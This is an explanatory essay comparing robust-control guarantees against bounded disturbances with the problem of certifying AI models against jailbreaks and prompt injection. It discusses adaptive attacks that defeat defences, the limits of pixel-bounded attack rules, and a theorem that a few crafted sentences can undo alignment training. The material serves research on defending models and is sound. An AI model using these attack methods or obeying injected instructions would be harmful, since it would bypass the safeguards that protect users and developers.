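# Bounded disturbance assumptions and adversarial inputs to AI models

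## What a guarantee against bounded disturbances says

Robust control is the branch of control engineering that designs machines to keep working despite outside disturbances or small errors in the engineer's model. It took shape in the late 1970s and the 1980s. Typically, the engineer sets a maximum strength for the disturbances, then proves that the machine stays safe under every disturbance up to that strength. Machine learning researchers later adopted the same form of guarantee, first for programs that label images and then for language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI assistants.

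A *disturbance* is an input that a system's designer does not choose, such as a gust of wind hitting an aircraft or a stranger's message to a chatbot. An aircraft designer can find out how hard the wind blows, but it is much less clear what the equivalent measure would be for a stranger's message.

### System, disturbance set, safety property

Every guarantee of this kind has three parts: a system, which is a rule for how things change from one moment to the next; a *disturbance set*, which contains the disturbances the guarantee covers; and a *safety property*, which must stay true for every disturbance in the set. For example, a guarantee that a robot will not fall over must state which pushes it covers.

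The notation in robotics is compact. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, write the system as

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), d(t))

where x is the state (for a robot, roughly its position and motion), u is the control input that the machine's own software chooses, and d is the disturbance, which may be anything in a set D. They also fix a failure set F of states that must never occur. A starting state counts as safe if some rule for choosing u keeps the state out of F for ever, whatever sequence of disturbances from D arrives. In the equation they solve, whoever picks the disturbance even gets to see the control input first.

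So a proof of this sort already covers a malicious opponent, because it holds whether the gusts are random or chosen by an enemy, as long as they stay inside D. The proof does depend on D, which together with the assumptions about f defines the conditions under which Oh and colleagues intend the guarantee to hold. A proof that the safety property holds for the whole disturbance set is called a *certificate*, though some certificates hold only with a stated statistical confidence.

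### A worked example

Take a room whose temperature differs from its target by x degrees. Every hour the heating halves the difference, while draughts and sunshine add w degrees, at most one degree either way:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t), with |w(t)| ≤ 1

Suppose the room starts within 2 degrees of the target. After an hour, the initial difference contributes at most 1 degree and the weather at most 1 more, so the room is still within 2 degrees. The same reasoning applies to every later hour, so a state that starts in the interval |x| ≤ 2 stays in it.

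Control theorists call such an interval robust positively invariant. *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (Wang and Axehill, 2026) defines a set this way if it lies within the limits on the state and every state that can follow a state in the set is also in the set. Checking one step is therefore enough to show that a state starting in the set always stays there, even though w may change arbitrarily from hour to hour.

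Suppose the safety property is that |x| never exceeds 3. If |w| is at most d, then once |x| is at most r, it stays so if 0.5r + d ≤ r, which means r ≥ 2d. Safety also requires r ≤ 3, so d can be at most 1.5. Any larger bound would allow a violation. Under a steady disturbance of 1.6, a room that starts exactly on target passes 3 in the fifth hour. Under a steady disturbance of 2, the difference runs 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and on towards 4, exceeding the limit from the third hour onwards.

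Wang and Axehill also analyse a procedure that finds every safe starting state at once. It begins with all permitted states, deletes those from which some disturbance leads outside the remaining set, and repeats until nothing changes. In the room with |w| ≤ 1, it deletes nothing, because even from 3 the worst next value is 2.5, so every permitted start is safe. With |w| ≤ 2, the first round leaves |x| ≤ 2, the second leaves only x = 0, and the third leaves nothing, so no starting temperature is safe.

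*Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (2023) notes that a set of states that is safe for one disturbance set stays safe when the disturbance set shrinks. A proof for disturbances bounded by 1.5 therefore also covers a bound of 1, but a proof for 1 does not show whether the set is safe for 1.5.

### Worst cases, averages and broken assumptions

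Suppose the weather is random, with w spread evenly between −2 and 2 and independent from hour to hour. In the long run, the room is within 3 degrees of its target about 99.3 percent of the time, and a month of temperature logs would show it almost always within that limit. But someone who could hold w at 2 would push the room over the limit in three hours and keep it there. The 99.3 percent is an average-case figure that depends on how the disturbances arise, whereas the interval argument covers the worst case and needs no assumption about how likely any disturbance is.

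Some guarantees fall in between. *Risk-Aware Stability, Ultimate Boundedness, and Positive Invariance* (2022) covers systems with both a bounded disturbance and random noise, and bounds the average over the worst few percent of outcomes. For the room, with |w| ≤ 1 plus noise of standard deviation 0.1 and the worst 5 percent as the cut-off, the interval widens from 2 to about 2.9, though individual outcomes may still land outside it. With the noise set to zero, the formula gives 2, which is the disturbance limit divided by one minus the factor 0.5.

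Oh and colleagues trained a simulated opponent to find damaging pushes against a four-legged robot. With their learned safety filter, the robot stayed safe in all 50 trials, compared with 16 percent of trials without any filter. This is good evidence, and better than random pushes would give, but it is not a certificate because the opponent's training may have missed a worse push.

A guarantee can fall short in two ways. First, it can be false. For example, it is false that |w| ≤ 1 keeps the room within 1.5 degrees once it starts there, because a room at x = 1.5 can reach 0.5 × 1.5 + 1 = 1.75 after one hour. Second, a guarantee can be true while its assumption fails. On a day when w reaches 2, the theorem about |x| ≤ 2 is still correct, but it doesn't apply. Even then, harm may not follow. One push of 2 from x = 2 takes the room to 3, right at the limit, and if the weather then returns to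 normal, the room drifts back.

Fixing a false guarantee requires a new proof, while fixing an unmet assumption requires either a larger disturbance set or something that actually keeps the disturbance within the assumed bound. Engineers usually look for such a constraint in measurements and physical limits. Most of the trouble with language models comes from unmet assumptions.

### Language models and the people who attack them

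A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, each a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, it computes how likely each possible next token is; the software picks one, appends it and repeats. The *context window* is the most text the model can take in at once. This text includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier messages, the user's latest message and any documents the system has fetched. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) reviews a growing body of work that treats this token-by-token process as a dynamical system, in the same sense as the room.

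In its taxonomy of attacks on AI, the US standards agency NIST (2025) attributes many of the security problems to models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. For example, a web page that the model is only meant to summarise arrives in the same stream as the developer's instructions. NIST compares this to SQL injection, a flaw that allowed text typed into a web form to run as a database command.

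Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text, then train it further on example answers and human ratings. The later training also teaches the model to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon. Refusal is a learned tendency, so engineers have no explicit rule to read and check. Many developers add *harm filters*, classifiers that label a prompt or an answer harmful or harmless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends layering such safeguards because each sometimes fails. It also found that attacks on safeguards were succeeding less often than a year before, though still at a relatively high rate.

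A *jailbreak* is a prompt, written by the user, that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In a *prompt injection*, the attacker is usually a third party who hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the user is often the victim. According to NIST, a jailbreak requires only the ability to query the model, while this indirect kind of injection requires control over some resource that the model will read.

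Injection matters most for *agents*, systems that run a language model in a loop and let it act through tools, for example to search the web, edit files or spend money. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent in control-theory terms. The state is that of the world, the agent's action is a string of tokens, and its observation is text, such as the code of a web page. Failure is defined by the outcome, regardless of what text the agent produced. For a shopping assistant, failure might be a bank balance below the user's monthly cost of living.

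Attackers also differ in what they know. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *white-box* attackers, who have the model's parameters and can compute how any change to the input alters the output, from *black-box* attackers, who can only send inputs. Some black-box attackers see the model's scores for each possible token, and others see only the finished text. An *adaptive attack* is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces.

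Worst-case and average-case figures diverge when attacks adapt to the defence. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour. Nasr and colleagues examined two defences that try to keep a model on the user's task, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the request. The success rate was as low as 1 percent against a benchmark's fixed list of injections, but above 95 percent for both defences against an automated search that adapted to them. The 1 percent figure was correct for the fixed list, as the 99.3 percent figure was for random weather.

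Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, made the same distinction for the field as a whole. They wrote that newer models might well be harder to attack on average, but that worst-case security had barely improved. Later results are more uneven. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested four leading models for jailbreaks that worked on more than three quarters of the requests in at least one dangerous domain. They found many in two of the models and none in the other two. This is a real difference between products, but they sampled only 1,500 of more than 100 million possible combinations of known techniques, and they warn that a clean result does not guarantee security.

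### Which input is w?

For image classifiers, researchers had a workable way to define and limit the disturbance. It is the change an attacker makes to a picture, commonly limited to 8/255 of the brightness range for each pixel, which is too little to turn a cat into a dog. As Rando and colleagues explain, the limit made sense because the right answer depends on the picture. If the attacker swaps the cat for a dog and the program answers "dog", the program is correct. The pixel limit was a proxy for the requirement that the picture still show a cat.

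A jailbreak doesn't have to stay close to an original prompt, because a model that gives instructions for building a weapon has failed whatever the prompt was. Researchers therefore tend to let the attacker send any prompt.

Which text counts as w depends on which parts of the input an attacker can write. Timm and colleagues divide a model's input into the system prompt, the message history, the user's prompt, tool definitions and results, and follow-up messages. In an ordinary chat window, the user writes only some of these. A customer with API access can often also write the system prompt and make up a history in which the model has already complied. The same model therefore has different disturbance sets in different products, and a certificate for one need not hold for another.

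*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) treats the conversation so far as the state and each new user message as the disturbance. It assumes that each message lies within a distance ε of some reference message, which is the same kind of bound as |w| ≤ 1. But this bound is part of the paper's definition of the attacker, and nothing in a chat window enforces it.

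For an agent, the natural candidate for w is any text an outsider can place where the agent will read it. The equation in Oh and colleagues takes the worst disturbance in D, whereas the one in Pandya and colleagues takes an expected value over what the agent will observe next. An expected value seems reasonable for ordinary web pages, but a page written to hijack the agent is not a draw from the ordinary distribution.

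The disturbance w can also be defined in a way that excludes the attacker's text. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) prove that a controller acting inside a simplified language model keeps a toxicity score a set distance below its threshold, and they compute how much disturbance the result tolerates. Their disturbance is an error in the controller's own correction signal. The prompt enters as the starting state, which must already satisfy the safety margin, so a hostile prompt can fall outside the theorem's assumptions before the first step. They acknowledge that their model treats the network's layers as continuous time and omits token sampling, so the theorem applies to this idealised system and its score, not to a deployed chatbot.

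Length is the one limit on w that every language model enforces. With a finite vocabulary and a finite context window, the set of possible prompts is finite, so the disturbance is literally bounded. But the set still contains every jailbreak that fits in the window. If even one of them works, no certificate can cover the whole set, just as no starting temperature was safe once w could reach 2. A usable guarantee has to cover a smaller set of prompts and come with an explanation of why an attacker could not send any of the others.

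## How control engineers justify a bound

Control engineers have had to justify bounds on disturbances since at least the 1960s. Their disturbances are mostly physical, which helps because engineers can measure quantities such as the strength of a gust. Still, some of the field's best-known results are about designs that failed although the theorems behind them were correct.

### Working backwards from the target

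In the 1960s, most theory of control under uncertainty treated disturbances as random and minimised an average cost. That requires a probability distribution, which is unknown for many disturbances. Schweppe (1968), in *Recursive state estimation*, considered how to track an evasive target. An evading pilot does not turn at random, but the aircraft's acceleration is limited. Schweppe therefore assumed only that the inputs and measurement errors had limited magnitude or energy. The calculation gives a region that always contains the target, instead of a single best estimate of its position. The smallest such region is usually impractical to compute, so Schweppe used an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere that is easier to update with each observation.

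*A minimax control problem for sampled linear systems* (Witsenhausen, 1968) applied the same kind of assumption to control. Every control law has a worst cost over all allowed disturbances, which Witsenhausen called its guaranteed performance. The minimax problem is to find the law whose worst cost is lowest. *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator II* (Mannini and Rawlings, 2026) reports that the Soviet researcher Bulgakov had worked out in the 1940s how far limited inputs could push a system by a given time, but that Western research remained largely disconnected from that work.

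Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, gave a general recipe for steering a system into a target set despite the worst disturbances. It starts at the final moment and works backwards. Write T(k+1) for the target at time k+1, W for the disturbance set and U for the controls the machine can apply. Each step back in time takes two calculations:

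E(k+1) = all points z such that z + w is in T(k+1) for every w in W

T(k) = all states x such that f(x, u) is in E(k+1) for some u in U

The first line shrinks the target to leave room for any disturbance. The second collects the states from which some control reaches the shrunken target, and these states become the target one step earlier.

Take a rocket that has to land upright. Its tilt is x degrees and, left alone, doubles every second. The engine can correct the tilt by up to 4 degrees each second, and gusts change it by up to 1 degree either way:

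x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with |u(t)| ≤ 4 and |w(t)| ≤ 1

The rocket must touch down within 5 degrees of upright. The last gust may add up to 1 degree, so the engine has to bring 2x + u within 4 degrees of upright. It can do so whenever |2x| ≤ 8, so one second before touchdown the tilt may be at most 4 degrees.

For the second before that, the tilt must end within 4 degrees instead of 5. This means 2x + u must be within 3 degrees of zero, which requires |2x| ≤ 7, so the tilt can be at most 3.5 degrees. This limit is exact. For example, from 3.6 degrees, a full correction and an outward gust give 7.2 − 4 + 1 = 4.2 degrees, and the same correction and gust in the next second give 5.4, which is above the 5-degree limit.

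Further steps give limits of 3.25 degrees, 3.125 degrees and so on, approaching 3. A rocket within 3 degrees can remain there as long as the gusts stay within the bound. If gusts can reach 3 degrees, the same procedure gives limits of 3 degrees, then 2, and then no safe tilt.

The guarantee depends on feedback, with the engine responding to the measured tilt each second. If the rocket instead followed three commands fixed in advance, the tilt from each gust would double every second until touchdown. Gusts of 1 degree could then add 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 degrees, and no starting tilt would be safe.

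A bound on the disturbance is incomplete unless the engineer also states what the adversary can observe before acting. Bertsekas and Rhodes treat nature as an adversary that picks each disturbance after seeing the control. They then reverse the order and show that the two orders generally give different safe sets. With gusts of up to 3 degrees, the rocket has no safe tilt three seconds before landing if the adversary sees the control first. If a sensor reads each gust before the engine acts, any tilt up to 1.5 degrees is safe.

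Bertsekas and Rhodes recommend describing disturbances with sets rather than probabilities when a set is easier to obtain, or when a tolerance must hold with certainty, as in spacecraft re-entry. Unless all the sets have flat faces, as a cube does, the exact calculation becomes extremely difficult, so they fit ellipsoids inside the exact sets. Every state in such an ellipsoid is safe, but the ellipsoid may leave out other safe states.

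### Energy, gain and errors in the model

The rocket's bound limits each gust separately. An engineer can instead limit the disturbance's total energy, which is the sum of its squared values over time. If the limit is 4, the weather could add 2 degrees in a single hour or 1 degree in each of four hours.

Mannini and Rawlings consider the energy budget a poor model of most physical disturbances. It makes the largest possible gust today depend on how much of the budget earlier gusts have used. A steady breeze also exceeds any finite energy budget if it blows for long enough. A human attacker with limited time or money does ration effort, so the budget may fit attackers better than it fits weather.

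Western research nevertheless turned mainly to energy bounds in the 1980s, through H-infinity control. The H-infinity norm of a stable linear system is the most it can amplify a disturbance, when the size of a signal is the square root of its energy. It equals the system's highest amplification of a steady oscillation at any frequency. The room whose temperature difference halves every hour multiplies the effect of constant weather by 2, but multiplies the effect of weather that changes sign every hour by only two thirds. The room's H-infinity norm is therefore 2.

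The same measure can bound errors in the model. An engineer treats whatever the model leaves out as a second system, connected in a loop with the modeled one. The gain of a system is its largest ratio of output size to input size. George Zames proved in 1966 that a loop of two stable systems is stable if the product of their gains is below 1, a result called the small-gain theorem.

Suppose a badly placed thermostat, missing from the model, adds a further 0.4x degrees each hour. The room has gain 2 and the thermostat 0.4, so the product is 0.8 and the loop is stable. If the room starts at the target temperature, the size of x is at most 2 × (size of w + 0.4 × size of x), so it is at most 10 times the size of w. The full equation is x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t), and a steady draught of 1 degree does push the room towards 10 degrees from its target, five times as far as the designer expected.

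With 0.6x instead, the product is 1.2 and the difference grows by 10 percent an hour. If the thermostat adds −0.6x, the product is also 1.2, but the room settles almost at once. The theorem gives no guarantee in either case because it uses only the size of the neglected effect.

The advantage for engineers is that they don't need to know what the neglected effect is. In a 1997 *Editorial*, Safonov and Fan quote Zames's hope of drawing useful conclusions "from only coarse information about a system". They recall that control theorists still saw the theorem as an "exotic plaything" in 1975.

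### An optimal design with no guaranteed margin

According to Safonov and Fan, a series of disappointments with linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, then the leading design theory, changed control engineers' minds. LQG assumes a linear model and random noise with a bell-shaped distribution, and it finds the controller with the lowest average cost. In one design study, an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. Another study, for the F-8C Crusader aircraft, recommended "common sense" changes to the theoretical design.

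Safonov and Fan blame too little attention to stability margins. A stability margin is the amount by which the real machine can differ from the model before the controlled system becomes unstable. When the controller can measure the whole state, the optimal design remains stable even if the actuator is half as strong as expected, or any amount stronger. But the controller usually has to estimate the state from noisy measurements. In 1978 John Doyle proved that the full LQG design, which includes the estimator, has no guaranteed margin.

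Doyle's counterexample has two state variables and one actuator, which is m times as strong as the designer believes. A correct model means m = 1. Stability requires both

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0 and 1 + (1 − m)df > 0

where f grows with the penalty the designer puts on errors and d with the noise the designer assumes. If f and d are both 10, these conditions allow m only between 0.92 and 1.01. An actuator 1 percent stronger than expected is enough to make the optimal system unstable. Larger values of f and d bring the permitted range as close to 1 as one likes. Engineers had often raised exactly these settings in the belief that it made a design less sensitive.

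Not every LQG design is fragile, but Doyle concluded that designers must check the margins of each one. The optimality theorem is correct, but it covers random noise of a stated strength, not errors in the actuator's strength.

### Disturbances that an adaptive controller cannot absorb

A similar problem soon appeared in adaptive control, where the controller adjusts its own settings as it runs so that it can handle a machine whose properties the engineer knows only roughly. By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved several such schemes stable. The proofs assumed that the engineer knew certain facts about the structure of the machine's dynamics, and they left out persistent disturbances.

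Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested what happens when neither assumption holds. Their simulated machine had one main response and a second, about 15 times faster, that the controller's design ignored. They set the controller to hold the output at 2 and added an oscillation of amplitude 0.5. At 16.1 radians per second, the loop amplified the oscillation and became unstable. At 8 radians per second, the output seemed to settle, but one of the controller's settings kept drifting until the system became unstable.

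The drift comes from the adjustment rule, which changes each controller setting at a rate proportional to the error multiplied by a measured signal. The disturbance is present in both, so their product contains the disturbance squared, which is never negative, and the setting creeps in one direction. Halving the disturbance makes the drift about four times slower but does not stop it. Rohrs and colleagues stress that the system eventually becomes unstable "no matter how small the disturbance". The small-gain theorem cannot guarantee stability here because the adjustment rule has infinite gain.

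Researchers concluded that no one could use the adaptive control algorithms of 1983 with confidence in practice. That was fair at the time, but a timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) lists modifications that restored bounded behaviour under bounded disturbances, followed by wide use in industry. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues keep the controller's adjustable settings inside fixed limits, which software can enforce even though the designer cannot keep disturbances out. They derive robustness to neglected dynamics for linear systems whose full state the controller can measure.

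### When the bound is slightly wrong

A proof that |w| ≤ 1 keeps the room within 2 degrees of its target does not cover a draught of 1.05. Input-to-state stability does. A system has this property if

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(largest |w| so far)

where β is a term for the starting state that fades to zero with time, and γ is a function that starts at zero and grows continuously with the disturbance. In the room, the starting difference halves every hour and the weather adds at most twice its own largest value, so the right-hand side is 0.5^t |x(0)| + 2 × (largest |w|). If the designer assumed a limit of 1 and the weather reaches 1.05, the long-run limit rises from 2 degrees to 2.1.

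The rocket's engine can hold the tilt within 2 degrees indefinitely if gusts are no more than 2 degrees. If gusts of 2.1 degrees always push outward, the tilt of an upright rocket goes to 2.1, 2.3, 2.7, 3.5 and then 5.1 degrees. After five seconds it has passed the landing limit, and it keeps growing. The bound was wrong by 5 percent in both cases, but the rocket fails because beyond a certain tilt even the engine's maximum correction is too weak.

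Violating the bound can still cause harm in a system with input-to-state stability. In the room with the hidden thermostat, γ multiplies the disturbance by 10 instead of 2, so an unexpected extra 0.5 degrees of draught can shift the temperature by 5 degrees.

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, use the property as a template for machines in which a language model chooses goals or settings while a fast conventional controller keeps the machine stable. They treat a wrong answer from the model as a disturbance, measured by how far the chosen setting is from the ideal one. Suppose the controller's output changes by at most 0.5 for each unit of error in the setting. An error of 0.3 then changes that output by at most 0.15, which would shift the temperature of a system like the room by at most 0.3 degrees.

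The calculation is easy once someone supplies the 0.3. Du and Chan assume an error bound that holds only with some probability, and call their result a design template rather than a theorem. They also report that earlier surveys of neighbouring fields each found that the research lacks a bounded description of language model error with a stability proof built on it.

### Four conditions for a meaningful bound

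An *operational design domain* is the set of conditions under which a system should work correctly and safely. For an automated car, it might be driving below a certain speed on dry roads in daylight. Oh and colleagues describe their disturbance set and model in these terms. This gives the bound a practical use as well as a mathematical one, because someone can slow or stop the system when conditions leave the domain. The cases above suggest four requirements that a bound must meet before anyone can rely on it this way.

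1. The distance tracks the effect. Two disturbances of the same size should do roughly the same damage. Plain amplitude often fails this test. Rohrs and colleagues used a constant disturbance of 3 to cause instability on roughly the timescale on which an oscillation of 0.5 had done so, which means that an amplitude limit would rate the constant disturbance as six times worse. Control engineers can usually correct for this by giving each frequency its own weight, since they can calculate how strongly a linear system responds to it.

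2. Something outside the designer's wishes enforces the limit. Physics limits how hard Schweppe's evasive aircraft can turn, and software can cap a controller's settings. Wind records are weaker support, because a storm can exceed them. Control often fails this condition where the bound concerns errors in the model. Nothing forced the actuator in Doyle's example to have exactly its expected strength. Rohrs and colleagues call it a fact of life that every physical system has fast dynamics outside its model, and that nobody can shut out every small disturbance, such as the hum of mains electricity.

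3. Damage grows gradually beyond the limit. Input-to-state stability is the formal version of this condition. The room meets it, but unstable machines with limited actuators often do not, as the rocket shows. Some of Doyle's optimal designs also fail it, since they turn unstable when the actuator's strength is off by 1 percent.

4. Operators can notice violations while the system runs. In the room this takes one subtraction, because w(t) = x(t+1) − 0.5x(t). If the difference goes from 2 degrees to 2.4 in an hour, the weather added 1.4, which is more than the assumed 1. The adaptive controllers fail here. Their output looked settled while a setting drifted towards instability, so an operator who watched only the output would have seen no reason to step in.

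Noticing a violation helps only if there is time to respond, so early detection and gradual damage are useful only together. If the weather keeps adding 1.4 degrees every hour, the room approaches 2.8 degrees but never reaches its limit of 3, so the operator can take as long as needed to find the draught. On the rocket, the first gust of 2.1 degrees leaves about four seconds to respond.

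## Describing what an attacker may send

Nothing limits what a person can type the way physics limits how hard an aircraft can turn. Stating a guarantee for a language model therefore requires working out which inputs an attacker could send, given the attacker's goals, access and resources. Research on image classifiers began with a simpler rule, and much of the later debate about text is a reaction to it.

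### How small pixel changes became the standard

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues made a leading image classifier mislabel pictures it had labelled correctly by slightly changing their pixels. The changed pictures usually looked the same as the originals to a person. Other researchers turned this finding into a game. The attacker receives a randomly chosen picture, may change each pixel value by up to a fixed amount, called the attacker's *budget*, and wins if the classifier mislabels the result. Computers usually store each colour of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the common budget of 8/255 lets each number rise or fall by up to 8.

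The rule made attacks easy to score because the original labels still apply to the altered pictures, so nobody has to relabel them by hand. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) explains that the inventors of the small-change test meant it as a toy problem and hoped its solutions would carry over to harder ones. Ian Goodfellow, one of the inventors, co-wrote the paper.

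By 2018 well over fifty papers on defences had used such rules, many of them citing security as the reason. The best defences essentially optimised the score itself and, contrary to hopes, did not seem to help against other kinds of attack. The pixel limit was also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel hardly changes how it looks, but can change many pixel values by far more than 8.

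### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues started instead from what attackers of real systems can do, and distinguished five sets of options.

| Attacker's options | What the attacker may send | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that no person can tell | A stop sign with invisible alterations that fool a self-driving car |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match, cropped to evade a copyright detector |
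| Non-suspicious input | Anything a person would take for a genuine input | An innocent-sounding television advert that triggers a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain payload | A spam email that still delivers its advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Whatever object unlocks the face scanner of a stolen phone |

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" reports finding no real system whose attacker would need an invisible change. The literature usually gives the example of an altered stop sign, but someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture to avoid detection, because the viewers want to see the match and will tolerate the cropping.

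A defence that works against small changes can fail completely when larger ones are allowed. Gilmer and colleagues tested the classifier of handwritten digits that had performed best under the pixel limit. When they altered only the background, by as much as they liked, every digit stayed readable but the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also caused misclassification, after a median of six tries and without any knowledge of the classifier.

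It also matters whether the attacker needs one particular input to succeed or can use any input that does. A spammer with a thousand versions of an advert needs only one that the filter misses. If the filter has an independent 1 percent chance of missing each version, the chance that at least one gets through is 99.996 percent. Gilmer and colleagues describe a simpler attack of this kind, in which the attacker sends unaltered inputs until the classifier makes a mistake. Many defences against small changes raised the error rate on unaltered pictures, which made this attack easier.

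The order of moves matters here, as it did for Bertsekas and Rhodes. An operator who sees last week's spam can retrain the filter on it, but a certificate is meant for the harder case, in which the defender fixes the model first and the attacker can study it before choosing an input.

### Why a jailbreak has no starting point

The safety property for an image classifier f has this form:

for every x′ within ε of x, f(x′) = the correct label of x

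The starting picture x determines which answer is right, so the property is *input-dependent*. For a chat model, let H be the set of harmful answers. The usual requirement is then:

for every prompt p, the answer to p is not in H

This property is *input-independent* because it doesn't refer to a starting prompt. Rando and colleagues see this as the difference between pictures and jailbreaks, and it means there is no natural limit on how much an attacker may change. A limit of five changed words would exclude jailbreaks that change six, although the sixth word takes the attacker no extra effort and the harm is the same.

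Some researchers draw a hopeful conclusion from the same fact. A chat model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context, whereas a classifier must output "guacamole" for guacamole and never for a cat. Rando and colleagues are doubtful, because an attacker can break a harmful request into innocent-looking questions and assemble the answers. It is also hard to define which outputs belong in H. A model that obeys "please repeat" followed by a harmful text will produce that text, but the attacker has learned nothing new. A model that refuses everything also satisfies the input-independent property. The further requirement to help with legitimate requests rules out such a model, but that requirement does depend on the input.

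The argument is weaker for a harm filter that reads prompts. Suppose the filter has to label the request "how do I break into my neighbour's house" as harmful, and an attacker adds twenty tokens of gibberish to the end. The gibberish doesn't change what the request means, so the filter should still label it harmful. "This request plus any twenty extra tokens is labelled harmful" is a sensible safety property, and the original request is a natural starting point for it.

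But the tester chose that starting point, and a burglar may choose another, such as asking which ground-floor windows open most quietly. In the terms of Gilmer and colleagues, the certificate covers only content-preserving changes to a given input, while the real attacker can use any input with the right payload. To cover the burglar, the certificate would have to hold around every wording of every question that serves the purpose, and nobody has a list of those. Similar wordings can also require different answers, since changing "my neighbour's house" to "my own house" makes the request legitimate.

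Prompt injection is a mixed case because the correct action depends on the user's instruction, which the attacker cannot alter, but the attacker's own text does not have to resemble any reference input. For example, sending an email is right if the user asked for it and wrong if the request appears only on a web page.

Researchers who defend the pixel limit reply that robustness to small changes is necessary, though not sufficient. An attacker who can send anything can also send a slightly altered input, so a filter that fails on twenty extra tokens will also fail against stronger attackers. A fixed rule also lets researchers score every defence on the same scale, while the result of an open-ended attack depends on who attacks and how hard they try. Rando and colleagues agree with much of this. They recommend precisely defined sub-problems for scientific work, and mention jailbreaks limited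 to a fixed-length prefix as a possible toy problem.

Small-change tests are a good way to reject a defence, because a failure inside the bound is a real failure, but passing them is a much weaker reason to choose one. The digit classifier ranked first under the pixel limit and scored zero when the background changed, so a ranking inside the bound may not hold outside it.

### Every prompt that fits

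A defender could avoid the question of starting points by assuming the attacker may send any prompt from the finite set that fits in the context window. According to *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023), the Falcon family of language models has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, which makes about 4.3 billion two-token prompts. At a thousand prompts per second, a tester could run all of these in 50 days, but running every three-token prompt would take about 8,900 years. There are about 10^48 prompts of ten tokens, roughly the length of a short sentence.

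A proof can cover a very large set of inputs. The weather in the heated room could take infinitely many values between −1 and 1, and a two-line argument covered them all. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has up to 10^3780 variants if each colour value may change by at most 8/255. That is about as many as there are prompts of 785 tokens, yet researchers can certify some classifiers over such sets because they can calculate a limit on how much a small change in pixel values affects the output. They have no such limit to calculate for the set of all prompts, which mixes recipes, insults and computer code, and a single working jailbreak still makes a guarantee over that set false.

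### Why long prompts can undo training

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a theoretical reason to expect jailbreaks in any model whose training has made bad behaviour rare without removing it. They treat the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ produces badly behaved text, P₊ produces well-behaved text, and α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. A prompt s changes the weights. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the bad component against the good one become

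α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

The attacker writes sentences that are typical of the bad component P₋ and unlikely under P₊. Wolf and colleagues assume that each such sentence raises the logarithm of the ratio P₋/P₊ by more than β on average, so the odds in favor of P₋ grow by a factor of about e^β per sentence. With β = 10, the factor is about 22,000. If P₋ starts with a weight α of two in a billion, the odds are roughly even after two sentences and 22,000 to 1 after three. If more training made P₋ a thousand times rarer, the odds after three sentences would be 22 to 1.

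The theorem scores each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). It assumes that the bad component's expected score is at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. Then for any ε above zero, there is a prompt of

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences

after which the expected score of the model's next sentence is below γ + ε. The example above, with ε = 0.1, gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough. Common countermeasures only lengthen the prompt. Letting the model write 100 answers and sending the best-behaved one adds about half a sentence. With a protective system prompt, the required length grows in proportion to the length of that prompt. In a conversation the model's own polite replies have a similar effect, so the user has to write more in total.

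For models in the Llama 2 family, Wolf and colleagues estimated log 1/α at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20, which gives a prompt of two to seven sentences for ε = 0.1. Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so to test the attack they trained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable and used its text as the prompt. The original model lost its good behaviour after about three sentences, close to the estimate, and a standard system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. This is a fair test of the mechanism, although disagreeable opinions are a much milder failure than help with a weapon.

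The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. Any distribution can be split into a worse and a better part, but the theorem requires the worse part to stay bad after every prompt and the two parts to stay distinguishable as the text grows. If a model gives a bad answer once in a thousand replies regardless of the prompt, no prompt makes bad behaviour more likely, and no split of the required kind exists. Real chat models do adapt to their context, so the mixture is a plausible picture of them. The theorem also covers only the model itself, and a separate harm filter might catch the attack prompts, since they consist of text that shows bad behaviour.

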